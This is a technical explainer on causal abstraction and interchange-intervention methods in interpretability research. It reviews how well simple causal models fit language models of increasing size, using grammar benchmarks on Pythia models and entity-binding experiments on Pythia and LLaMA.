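# Causal abstraction results on language models of increasing size

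## How a causal model is tested inside a network, and what a change with size would look like

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm and picks out the part of the network thought to hold one of its intermediate results. They then overwrite that part with the values it has on a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since about 2020, researchers have used the method on language models, networks that continue a text by predicting its next word, on tasks ranging from subject–verb agreement to addition.

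A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models under study range from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions, and most of the detailed explanations are of small ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed models of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. These were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and the plan was to start with the simplest and work up. But people who want such explanations, for instance to check a system for unsafe behaviour, mostly want them for large models, and explanations of small models may not carry over. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied the techniques to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The techniques worked and identified a small set of components behind the model's multiple-choice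 answers, but the account of what those components do was only partly right when the answer labels were random. One therefore has to measure separately whether the techniques work on a large model and whether the resulting explanation is accurate.

### Swapping a variable

A causal model is a small graph of variables, each computed from others by a fixed rule. It represents an algorithm in a form that allows intervention, which means setting one variable by hand and using the rules to recompute every variable that depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One candidate causal model computes x + y first and then adds z. Another computes y + z first and then adds x. Both models give the same answer for every input, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3), so observing the network's answers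 cannot distinguish between them.

An interchange intervention can test the hypothesis that a network adding x, y and z stores x + y at a particular place. It uses two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, researchers run the base but set x + y to its value on the source, 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, they run the source and record the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) at the hypothesized place, then run the base and overwrite that place with the recorded activations. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because a place that held y + z would also give 1 + 11 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the output would be 12 if the place held x + y and 13 if it held y + z. Researchers therefore run the test on many pairs of inputs.

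The usual worked example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, written (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The obvious causal model has a left variable for x1 = x2, a right variable for x3 = x4, and an output that compares them.

With (A, A, B, C) as the base input, the left variable is true and the right is false, so the output is false. With (D, E, F, F) as the source input, left is false and right is true, so the output is again false. Running the base with the source's left variable makes both variables false, so they agree and the output should become true. Since both inputs give false on their own, a network can't produce true by ignoring the swap or by copying the source's answer.

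A rival causal model might store only the identity of x1 and do all the comparing in the last step. It also predicts true for the two inputs above, because putting D in first place gives (D, A, B, C), where neither pair matches. If the source is (D, D, F, F) instead, the two models' predictions differ. The left variable is then true in both inputs, so swapping it leaves the answer false, while swapping the identity of x1 still makes the answer true.

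In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the main theoretical treatment, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ran this test exhaustively on a network whose weights they set by hand. They assigned four neurons of the first hidden layer to the left variable and four to the right. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 triples for swapping both from separate sources. The network matched the causal model in every case.

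### Scoring a partial match

Networks trained in the ordinary way rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers need a graded score for how well the model predicts the network's behaviour under interventions. The 2021 paper took 1,000 examples, tried all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest subset of examples on which every swap gave the predicted result. The usual measure now is simpler. It is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. The theory paper credits IIA to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

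In a made-up example, a network answers 90% of ordinary hierarchical equality inputs correctly, and someone runs 100 swaps on it. The causal model predicts that the answer will flip in 50 of them and stay the same in the other 50. The network's output matches the prediction in 35 of the flip cases and 45 of the others, so IIA is 80%.

Guessing would score 50%. A swap at a place that has no effect on the output would also score 50%, because the network would give its ordinary answer. That answer is right for 45 of the 50 cases that should stay the same and, because of the network's errors, for 5 of the 50 that should flip. This baseline depends on how many of the swaps should flip the answer. If only 20 of the 100 should, a swap with no effect scores 74%. To guard against this, Geiger and colleagues in 2021 singled out "impactful" pairs, those where the intervention should change the output.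 The made-up network scores 70% on those pairs alone.

IIA should also be compared with task accuracy. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in the theory paper. An IIA of 80% is therefore a better result in a network that is right 90% of the time than in one that is right 99% of the time. One correction divides IIA's gain over chance by task accuracy's gain over chance. With chance at 50%, the first network scores (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75%. Suppose a larger network reaches an IIA of 86% with a task accuracy of 98%. Its raw score is six points higher, but its corrected score is (86 − 50) / (98 − 50), which is also 75%. The correction is rough because task accuracy is not a strict upper limit on IIA and a high IIA can be spurious.

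### Finding the variable

In the hand-built network, the right neurons were known in advance. In a transformer, most tests target the residual stream, the vector at each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one) that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues point out that this vector has no privileged basis. If we rotate it, and rotate the matrices that read from and write to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a variable to occupy a single coordinate, and it may well lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

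A test therefore needs a function that translates activations into candidate variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this function the alignment map. It has to be invertible so that the variables can be translated back into activations after the swap. The simplest alignment map is the identity map, which takes the neurons as they are. A linear map, usually a rotation, lets a variable occupy any set of directions, and a non-linear map also allows curved arrangements.

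Early work tried out groups of neurons one after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, the same stepwise reduction of error that trains networks in the first place. One round goes like this:

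1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activation vector at a chosen place in each run.
2. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate back, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with what the causal model predicts, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

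Only the rotation changes. The network's weights and the causal model stay as they are.

When k is 1 the whole operation fits on a line. Write b for the base activation, s for the source activation and a for the learned direction, a vector of length 1. The new activation, in the form that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use, is

b′ = b + (a·s − a·b) a

The bracket is the difference between the two activations as measured along a. Everything at right angles to a keeps its base value.

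The DAS paper uses a two-neuron network to show why the rotation matters. The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, but its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. It answers true when its two hidden neurons sum to more than 1.8. The neurons are at (−0.34, 0.94) on the base (0, 1) and at (0.60, 1.28) on the source (1, 1). Setting p to its source value should make the answer true. Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network answers false and the hypothesis seems to fail. But the network represents p along the direction a = (0.94, 0.34), not in a single neuron. Since a·b is 0 and a·s is 1, swapping the value along a gives b′ = (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network answers true.

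DAS is still the common tool. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits it with making interchange interventions practical beyond small controlled settings. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to the language model Alpaca. Recent versions, such as the one in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), learn only the k directions to be swapped instead of the full rotation. For a vector of 512 numbers and k = 2, that cuts the trainable numbers from about 262,000 to about 1,000. The researcher still has to choose k, which in standard DAS requires a manual search (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026).

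### The first results, on very small networks

Geiger and colleagues first ran DAS on three-layer networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, which solved hierarchical equality perfectly on objects that were not in the training data. They tested the causal model with both equalities, a model with only the left equality, and the alternative model that stores the identity of x1. The table gives IIA by layer when half the layer's width is swapped for each variable, with chance at 0.50.

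| Causal model | Width 16: layers 1, 2, 3 | Width 32: layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.53 |
| Left equality only | 0.90, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.65, 0.50 |
| Identity of x1 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.55, 0.52 |

All three causal models solve the task perfectly, but only those with equality variables describe what happens in the first layer. This finding depended on the learned rotation. For both equalities in layer 1, the search through groups of neurons scored 0.60, and the closest neuron-aligned version of the rotation scored 0.73. The team also tested whether the directions that carried the left equality actually recorded the first object. A second search within those directions scored 0.50 to 0.51, so the network seems to store the relation and discard the objects.

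These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the pairs on which DAS trained the rotation. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and ten runs, and found the same pattern with linear maps, including the steep fall by layer 3.

A second experiment in the DAS paper shows that a perfect score on one causal model doesn't rule out a more accurate one. The team fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers per token, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. A causal model with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words ("taxi" entails "car") reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But the directions for the word relation split almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.98, into parts that encode the identities of the words. The apparent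 stored relation was therefore a pair of stored words, from which later layers could work out the relation.

### Three ways the fit could depend on size

A causal model that fits a small language model well may fit larger ones less well. In that case, IIA would fall relative to task accuracy, and no other causal model of similar simplicity would do better. This would suggest that larger models solve the task in a more diffuse way, or in several ways at once, so short algorithms describe them less and less well. The fit may also hold as size increases. The same causal model would then predict the effects of swaps about as well at every size, even if the variable moves to a different layer.

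A larger network might instead need a different causal model. The old one would stop predicting the results of swaps and a new one would predict them, as if the network had moved from storing the identity of x1 to storing whether two values are equal. This would be much better for understanding large models than degradation, though an explanation from a small model would still be misleading when applied to a large one.

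Testing only one causal model can't distinguish degradation from a change of causal model, because IIA falls in both cases. Telling them apart requires testing at least one serious alternative at every size. The alternative must be simple, because if a causal model can be as detailed as the network, some causal model will always fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit (the set of components that together produce a behaviour) counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. IIA can also fall because gradient descent failed to find a variable that is present.

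### What a comparison between sizes has to keep fixed

To attribute a change in IIA to model size, a study has to keep the task, the causal model, the search method and the number of swapped dimensions the same. It also has to account for task accuracy and run a control for what the search can achieve by itself.

The choice of causal model affects the score because some causal models are harder to fit than others. In layer 7 of BERT, with 256 dimensions swapped, the causal model with two variables scored 0.67 and the one with only the word relation scored 0.91. Comparing the first causal model's score in one network with the second's score in another would show a difference that comes from the causal models rather than the networks.

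The search method includes the alignment map. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a non-linear map, the drop in score between the first and third layers of the hierarchical equality networks disappeared. The search method also includes the rule for choosing where to intervene. Larger models have more layers, so a study that reports the best score across all layers gives them more chances at a high score.

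The number of swapped dimensions can be held fixed as a count or as a share of the network's width, and the choice can decide whether scores seem to change with size. In the DAS paper's small networks, the causal model with both equalities scored 0.97 at width 16 and 0.93 at width 32 when two dimensions were swapped, an apparent loss. When half the width was swapped, it scored 1.00 and 0.99. The score for the left equality alone rose with width under either rule. Two widths and three runs are far too few to establish a trend. The problem is bigger in language models, whose residual streams range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. As the stream widens, a fixed count becomes a smaller share of it, while keeping the share fixed means swapping more dimensions. Even a single direction has one trainable number for each dimension of the stream, so DAS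 itself gets more powerful as models grow.

Arora and colleagues use a control task to measure how much of an effect comes from the search itself. The control task replaces the real answers with arbitrary ones, so where the model should continue with "he" or "she", the search has to make it produce "dog" or "give". The model should have no mechanism for this, so any effect on the control task comes from the search. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

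Task accuracy is the hardest condition to meet with real models. On the grammar tasks in *CausalGym*, where chance is 0.50, average accuracy rises from 0.62 in a model with 14 million parameters to 0.89 in one with 6.9 billion. A study can report accuracy next to IIA, leave out the sizes that fail the task, or test each model only on inputs it gets right, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021. The last option is the cleanest for a single model, but it complicates comparisons across sizes. The inputs a weak model gets right are probably the easy ones, so it would face an easier test than a stronger model.

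## Grammar features in Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them come mostly from size. Arora and colleagues ran the same search with the same settings on nine of these models for *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 English grammar tasks.

Every task consists of minimal pairs: two sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words. "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". The tasks fall into five groups:

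- agreement, as in the example above
- licensing, which concerns words like "any" and "themselves" that need a particular kind of context
- garden paths, sentences whose beginning suggests the wrong structure
- subordination, where an opening "While" means that a main clause still has to come
- long-distance dependencies, such as "I know what the uncle grabbed", which can stop there because "what" already serves as the object

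The causal model is about as small as possible, with one two-valued variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, determining the next word. After a swap, the causal model always predicts the source input's next word, unlike in the hierarchical equality task. A direction that only stored the upcoming word would therefore pass the test. The benchmark measures how well a search can locate and move a grammatical feature, but it provides little evidence about longer algorithms. It also includes no alternative causal model, so it can't detect whether language models switch algorithms as they grow.

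DAS learns a single direction in the residual stream, separately for each layer and each segment of the sentence template. Each direction is trained on 400 examples (200 sampled pairs, each used both ways) and tested on 100 others. The overall score is the largest effect among the segments at each layer, averaged over layers and tasks.

### The log odds-ratio

CausalGym doesn't use IIA. Its score compares the odds between the two candidate words before and after the swap:

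log [ (p(base word) / p(source word) before) × (p(source word) / p(base word) after) ]

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.06 after "The author near the senators", so the odds are 10 to 1 for "is". After a swap from the plural sentence, "is" gets 0.05 and "are" gets 0.50, so the odds are 10 to 1 for "are". The score is log(10 × 10), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A swap that leaves the odds unchanged scores 0.

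This measure has no upper limit and depends on the model's confidence. If a swap moves a second model from 100-to-1 odds in favor of "is" to 100-to-1 odds in favor of "are", it scores 9.2. Both swaps would count as successes under IIA. A rising score across sizes may therefore mean only that larger models are more confident in their grammatical predictions.

### Results at nine sizes

The table gives the DAS effect (the log odds-ratio) and its selectivity, with "dog" and "give" as the control words. It also includes two comparisons that involve less searching. The first uses a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict from the activation which of the two kinds of sentence the model has read. The probe's weights serve as the direction for the swap. Tigges and colleagues tested probes in a similar way in a 2023 study of how language models represent sentiment. The second comparison, the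 whole-vector swap, replaces the entire activation and needs no training.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Task accuracy | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Whole-vector effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 0.74 | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.77 | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.82 | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
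| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.86 | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 4.16 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.86 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.88 | 9.58 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.88 | 8.88 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.89 | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 4.20 |

The DAS effect rises with model size until somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then levels off. Much of the rise is probably because larger models do the tasks better. The smallest model scores below 60% on 15 of the 29 tasks, where chance is 50%, so there is often hardly a feature to find. The largest scores below 60% on only three.

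DAS selectivity peaks at 410 million parameters and then falls by 37%, while probe selectivity peaks at 1 billion and then falls by only 11%. Someone who looked only at DAS selectivity might conclude that grammar features become harder to isolate in larger models.

The two selectivity columns are not directly comparable, because DAS trains a new direction for the control words, whereas a probe never sees the model's output and uses the same direction for both tasks. The probe's control effect should be near zero but is often negative, so its selectivity can exceed its raw effect (4.20 against 3.69 at 410 million parameters). The most extreme case is a task with sentences like "What the young man did was", where the whole-vector swap in the largest model has an effect of 5.81 and a selectivity of 12.71. The likely reason is that the control words aren't neutral, since "give" is a natural next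 word after "did was" and the arbitrary labels happen to reward the opposite. The trend in probe selectivity is more informative than its level.

### Why DAS selectivity falls

One explanation is that the search trains more numbers in wider models, from 128 in the smallest to 4,096 in the largest.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the whole vector doesn't affect the output, because the second number is 0 in both. But swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) produces (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second number and so may change the output, even though the two inputs didn't differ in anything the later layers use.

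Something like this seems to happen in the 14-million-parameter model. On one task that requires choosing between "ever" and "never", the model is right 38% of the time. Swapping the whole vector has an effect of only 0.10, while DAS has an effect of 5.50 and a selectivity of 1.13. A positive selectivity therefore doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses the feature.

The averages fit this explanation. Between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, selectivity drops by 1.48, but the DAS effect drops by only 0.29. So roughly four fifths of the fall in selectivity comes from DAS getting better at producing the control words, rather than from a weaker effect on the real ones.

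Width also seems to matter when depth is constant. Subtracting selectivity from the DAS effect gives a rough measure of what DAS achieves on the control task. This difference grows with width in the three six-layer models, from 2.10 to 3.07 to 4.73. It also grows from 6.28 to 6.59 between the two 24-layer models and from 6.31 to 7.47 between the two 32-layer models. Width can't explain all of the variation, because the difference is 7.40 in the 1-billion-parameter model and only 6.31 in the 2.8-billion one, which is wider but has twice as many layers. The wider model in each same-depth comparison also has more parameters overall. A cleaner test would confine the DAS search to the same number of dimensions at every model size.

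The data mostly rule out a second explanation, that averaging over more layers dilutes the score. If a feature matters in a fixed number of layers, a deeper model will have a lower average. But selectivity falls from 3.96 to 2.99 between the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which both have 24 layers. The whole-vector effect is also averaged in the same way, and it stays flat.

The third possibility is that one direction no longer suffices because larger models spread a feature over several. If so, a single direction should capture a smaller share of the whole-vector effect as models grow. For probes, the share falls from 99% at 160 million parameters to 81% at 6.9 billion. Most of the decline comes from the garden-path and subordination tasks, where the share drops from 103% to 55%. On the tasks with "any", "ever" and long-distance "what" or "who", it falls only from 100%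 to 96%.

There is reason to be cautious about that decline, since some of it may come from how well the probes were tuned. A simpler kind of direction, the line between the average activations of the two classes, shows a much smaller drop. It captures 64% of the whole-vector effect on the garden-path and subordination tasks at 160 million parameters and 57% at 6.9 billion. Running DAS with two, four and eight directions at every size, each with its own control, would settle whether tuning contributes to the decline, but CausalGym only tests single directions.

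Numerical precision and the learning rate may also contribute to the fall in selectivity. Arora and colleagues ran the models up to 410 million parameters at full precision and the larger ones at half precision, and selectivity starts to fall exactly at that switch. It keeps falling among the three largest models, which use the same number format, so precision is at most part of the cause. They also chose the learning rate for DAS using the three smallest models, and it may suit the larger ones less well.

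### Agreement holds steady

Averaging the per-task results within each group shows that the fall in DAS selectivity is far from uniform.

| Group (number of tasks) | DAS selectivity, 410M | DAS selectivity, 6.9B | Whole-vector effect, 410M | Whole-vector effect, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (4) | 3.73 | 3.74 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Licensing (7) | 2.53 | 1.78 | 4.84 | 4.90 |
| Garden paths (6) | 5.50 | 2.46 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
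| Subordination (4) | 6.38 | 4.15 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| Long-distance dependencies (8) | 2.96 | 1.66 | 3.87 | 4.11 |

Agreement is the benchmark's best test of the effect of size because task accuracy hardly varies. Every model with at least 160 million parameters scores at least 94% on each of the four tasks. Across these models, which span a 43-fold increase in size, DAS selectivity for agreement stays between 3.40 and 4.12 with no trend, so this simple causal model still fits as size increases. In the largest model, the DAS effect is 5.04, only slightly above the whole-vector effect, so the search adds little to the effect of the model's own activations.

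Much of the peak at 410 million parameters comes from the six garden-path tasks. On one of them, selectivity rises from 2.15 at 160 million parameters to 9.84 at 410 million, then falls to 2.85 at 1 billion, which looks more like a quirk of one model than part of a trend. Without these tasks, average selectivity still falls by 30% between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

### Later studies of single directions

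Few studies of grammar allow even this much comparison. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% used interventions.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied the single-direction method to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In a filler-gap construction, a word such as "who" or "what" stands in for something missing later in the sentence. The team trained a direction on some constructions, such as embedded questions ("I know who the man liked"), and tested it on others, such as clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). This is a harder test than CausalGym's, where training and test sentences come from the same template.

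The directions transferred to unseen filler-gap constructions. In single-clause sentences, their effect on these constructions was significantly larger than on two controls, subject–verb agreement and a task that contrasted transitive with intransitive verbs, at every position and all three model sizes. Regression estimates of the average effect, from the smallest model to the largest, were 9.06, 7.68 and 9.15 at the verb and 2.70, 2.74 and 2.59 at the word "the". The estimates show no downward trend, and the dip at the verb at 2.8 billion parameters matches the one in CausalGym (9.58, 8.88 and 9.95). But the study has no control with arbitrary words, and all three sizes lie in the range where CausalGym's DAS effect had already levelled off.

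A method that requires no training gives similar results. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) replaced the whole output of individual components, such as attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions), so the method involved no flexible search. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a few heads in the middle layers carried most of the filler-gap information to the end of the sentence, and these heads were largely the same across constructions.

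The pattern stayed localized and shared in the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although models with more layers processed the grammar features in earlier layers. Those two models have the same depth but different widths, and their patterns looked alike. Kumon and Yanaka also report that DAS results fluctuated a lot on sentences unlike the training data, while results from their own method were consistent. This supports the view that the fall in DAS selectivity comes from DAS rather than the models. However, they compared model sizes using plotted patterns, so they could have missed a moderate change in strength.

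Differences between model families can be as large as differences due to size. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied why "I know what he looked down and saw" sounds fine and "I know what he hates art and loves" doesn't. They trained single directions in three models with at most about half a billion parameters (GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B). The directions that separate the two kinds of sentence had strong effects from early in the sentence onwards in GPT-2, but their effects were weak until the final position in the other two models. Someone comparing a small GPT-2 with a large Qwen could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

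The most recent study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), explicitly tested the effect of model size, though on transfer between languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues trained a direction in one language, for instance on Italian subject–verb agreement, and applied it in another. They covered 15 languages and three kinds of construction in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They expected smaller models to share more between languages because they have less room for separate mechanisms.

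Model size had no significant effect on the strength of transfer at any of the nine sentence positions analysed. At three of the nine, all in the agreement tasks, transfer in larger models depended slightly more on grammatical similarity between the languages. The study compared only four models, from three families and with different training data, so it could have detected only a very large effect of size.

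## Entity binding in Pythia and LLaMA models

Entity binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity, and it needs more than the single two-valued variable used in the grammar tests. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a language model should continue "Bob lives in the city of" with "Bangkok". To do so, it needs a record of which person goes with which country. Because the pairing is new in every text, this record has to be in the model's activations rather than its weights.

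Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a causal model of entity binding. They tested it on Pythia models and Meta's LLaMA models, and concluded that larger models' representations can be more structured and easier to interpret. If that is right, the causal model fits larger language models better, whereas people who want to explain large models tend to fear the opposite.

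In the causal model, each pair gets a binding ID, an abstract tag that doesn't depend on the words in the pair. Alice and France both have tag 0, and Bob and Thailand both have tag 1. The answer to a question about Bob is the country whose tag matches his. The hypothesis also requires that the activations at a name or country contain nothing else that matters for the answer. A network could instead store the pairing directly, with the activations at "Thailand" recording that it is Bob's country. A network of either design would answer every ordinary question correctly, so distinguishing the two requires interventions.

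### Factorizability and position independence

If the activations at "France" contain only the country and tag 0, the activations of any other country with tag 0 should be able to replace them. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in Greece and Dan lives in Peru. "Greece" also has tag 0 because it belongs to the first pair. After the activations at "France" are overwritten with those at "Greece", the model should output Athens as Alice's city and still output Bangkok as Bob's. If the activations at "Greece" instead encoded "Carol's country", the swap should leave no country bound to Alice.

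Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations at the chosen word in every layer. They kept the activations at the other names and countries fixed, so the swap couldn't work by changing those. For names, they also swapped the activations at the next token, because these turned out to carry binding information too.

In LLaMA-30B, the results matched the prediction. Replacing the first person's country made the new country's capital the likely answer for that person and left the answer for the second person unchanged. When both the name and the country of the first pair were replaced, the model answered a question about the new name with the new capital. For a question about the old name, which no longer had a matching tag, the model gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

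Factorizability does not rule out that the network simply matches the first name with the first country by their positions in the text. Pythia and LLaMA allow a direct test because their attention heads compute position separately at every layer, using rotary position embeddings. A researcher can therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, then did the same with the countries. If the network matched by position, the answers should have switched, but they hardly changed for names and changed a little for countries. This is position independence, and Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any mechanism with both factorizability and position independence amounts to binding IDs.

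The small change for countries was that a capital became more probable the later its country appeared to be in the text, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each candidate's median log probability across questions. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't produce high accuracy unless the network's probabilities already help distinguish them. But the accuracies below are for corrected choices among the candidates in the text, and the network's uncorrected answers may be worse.

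### Switching the tags

The simplest way for activations to contain both a country and a tag is addition. For a country a in pair k, the hypothesis is

activation = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) is a vector for the country and b(k) is a vector for the tag. Names have their own versions of f and b. Nobody can observe b(k) by itself, but subtracting France-in-first-place from France-in-second-place would leave b(1) − b(0). In practice, Feng and Steinhardt took 500 random samples and averaged the difference between the activations of the second country in one text and the first country in another. The countries themselves average out, leaving an estimate of the difference between the tags.

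They then applied what they call a mean intervention, adding the difference vector to the activations at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand". This should give France tag 1 and Thailand tag 0, which would put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy against the original text, so a complete switch scores 0, and a network that had only lost the pairings between people and countries would score about 0.50.

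| Question about | No change | Countries' tags switched | Names' tags switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First person, random vectors | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person, random vectors | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is hard to explain without matching tags. Switching either set of tags reverses the answers, and switching both restores the original answers. Random vectors of the same length have no effect. The pattern is just as clear when each sentence links a name, a country and a hobby.

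Mean interventions also avoid two of the problems with comparing models of different sizes. Unlike a DAS direction, a difference vector is an average computed without reference to the output, so a wider residual stream doesn't make it easier to find a vector that forces the answer. The intervention also covers all layers at once, so a deeper network doesn't provide more chances of a good score. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) adds a safeguard to this kind of test by estimating the tag vectors on one half of the entities and applying them to the other half.

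The tags seem to be general-purpose. For texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt first erased the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added difference vectors estimated on various tasks. Vectors from the capitals task itself restored accuracy to 0.88. Accuracy was 0.87 with vectors from sentences that list both names before both countries, 0.80 with those from a task about people's favorite foods, and 0.71 with those from a task about colored shapes. Vectors from short biographies raised it only to 0.47, perhaps because each attribute there is about a sentence long and has no single word that could carry the tag.

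In LLaMA-13B, however, mixtures of the difference vectors also worked as tags, even some well outside the range of the originals, so the tags are not discrete symbols. Accuracy fell to around 50% when the tags of two pairs were close together.

### Does the fit improve with size?

For the size comparison, Feng and Steinhardt ran the capitals task with three pairs on Pythia and LLaMA models and rotated the tags. If the third pair is Carol and Greece, Alice gets Bob's tag, Bob gets Carol's and Carol gets Alice's. They added the difference between the new tag and the old one to each activation. An answer counts as correct if it fits the rotated pairing, so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok, and the score is the average over both directions of rotation. The score is in effect an IIA, except that the new value comes from an average over many texts instead of a single source input.

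Every rotation should change the answer, so an intervention that has no effect would score poorly. With such an intervention, a network that is right 90% of the time would score about 5%, because some of its errors would happen to match the new pairing.

Feng and Steinhardt report that the interventions work better as models grow and that only the larger models have binding IDs. They present this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret. They also speculate that large models from unrelated families are converging on the same way of representing such information.

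But the score was likely to rise with model size even if the fit stayed the same. A network can hardly follow the rotated pairing more reliably than the original one, and a network that can't do the task at all will score about a third in every condition. A fair comparison would therefore correct the score for task accuracy, as with IIA. Feng and Steinhardt measured each model's accuracy without an intervention, but they based their conclusion on the rise in the uncorrected score.

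Another of their experiments shows how much the correction can matter. They left LLaMA-65B out of the size comparison because of the computing it required, but used it for a harder version of the capitals task with two pairs. This version adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan", and the model has to say which color Alice likes. Averaged over the two people, LLaMA-65B's accuracy was 0.76. Switching the countries' tags lowered it to 0.27 and switching the names' tags lowered it to 0.25, but with both switched it was 0.74.

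These drops of about 50 points are half the size of the 98 or 99 points for LLaMA-30B on the easier task, but the causal model fitted almost as well. The network is right 76% of the time on the harder task, so a perfect reversal would leave it right 24% of the time, and the results come within three points of that. The effect in the main comparison could likewise rise with size just because larger models do the task better.

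The smallest Pythia models probably can't do the task. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can recall but did not intervene on activations. With one pair to remember, Pythia's 70-million-parameter model was right 7% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. If a network doesn't bind anything, an intervention has no binding to redirect, so a low score isn't evidence about whether the network's representations are structured.

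For larger models, they recorded the number of pairs at which recall first falls below the midpoint between its one-pair level and chance. This number was 3 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 4, 6, 4 and 4 for those with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The task differs from the capitals task, so the numbers don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that three pairs, the number used in the size comparison, is close to the limit for Pythia models. Near that limit, small differences in ability should produce large differences in accuracy.

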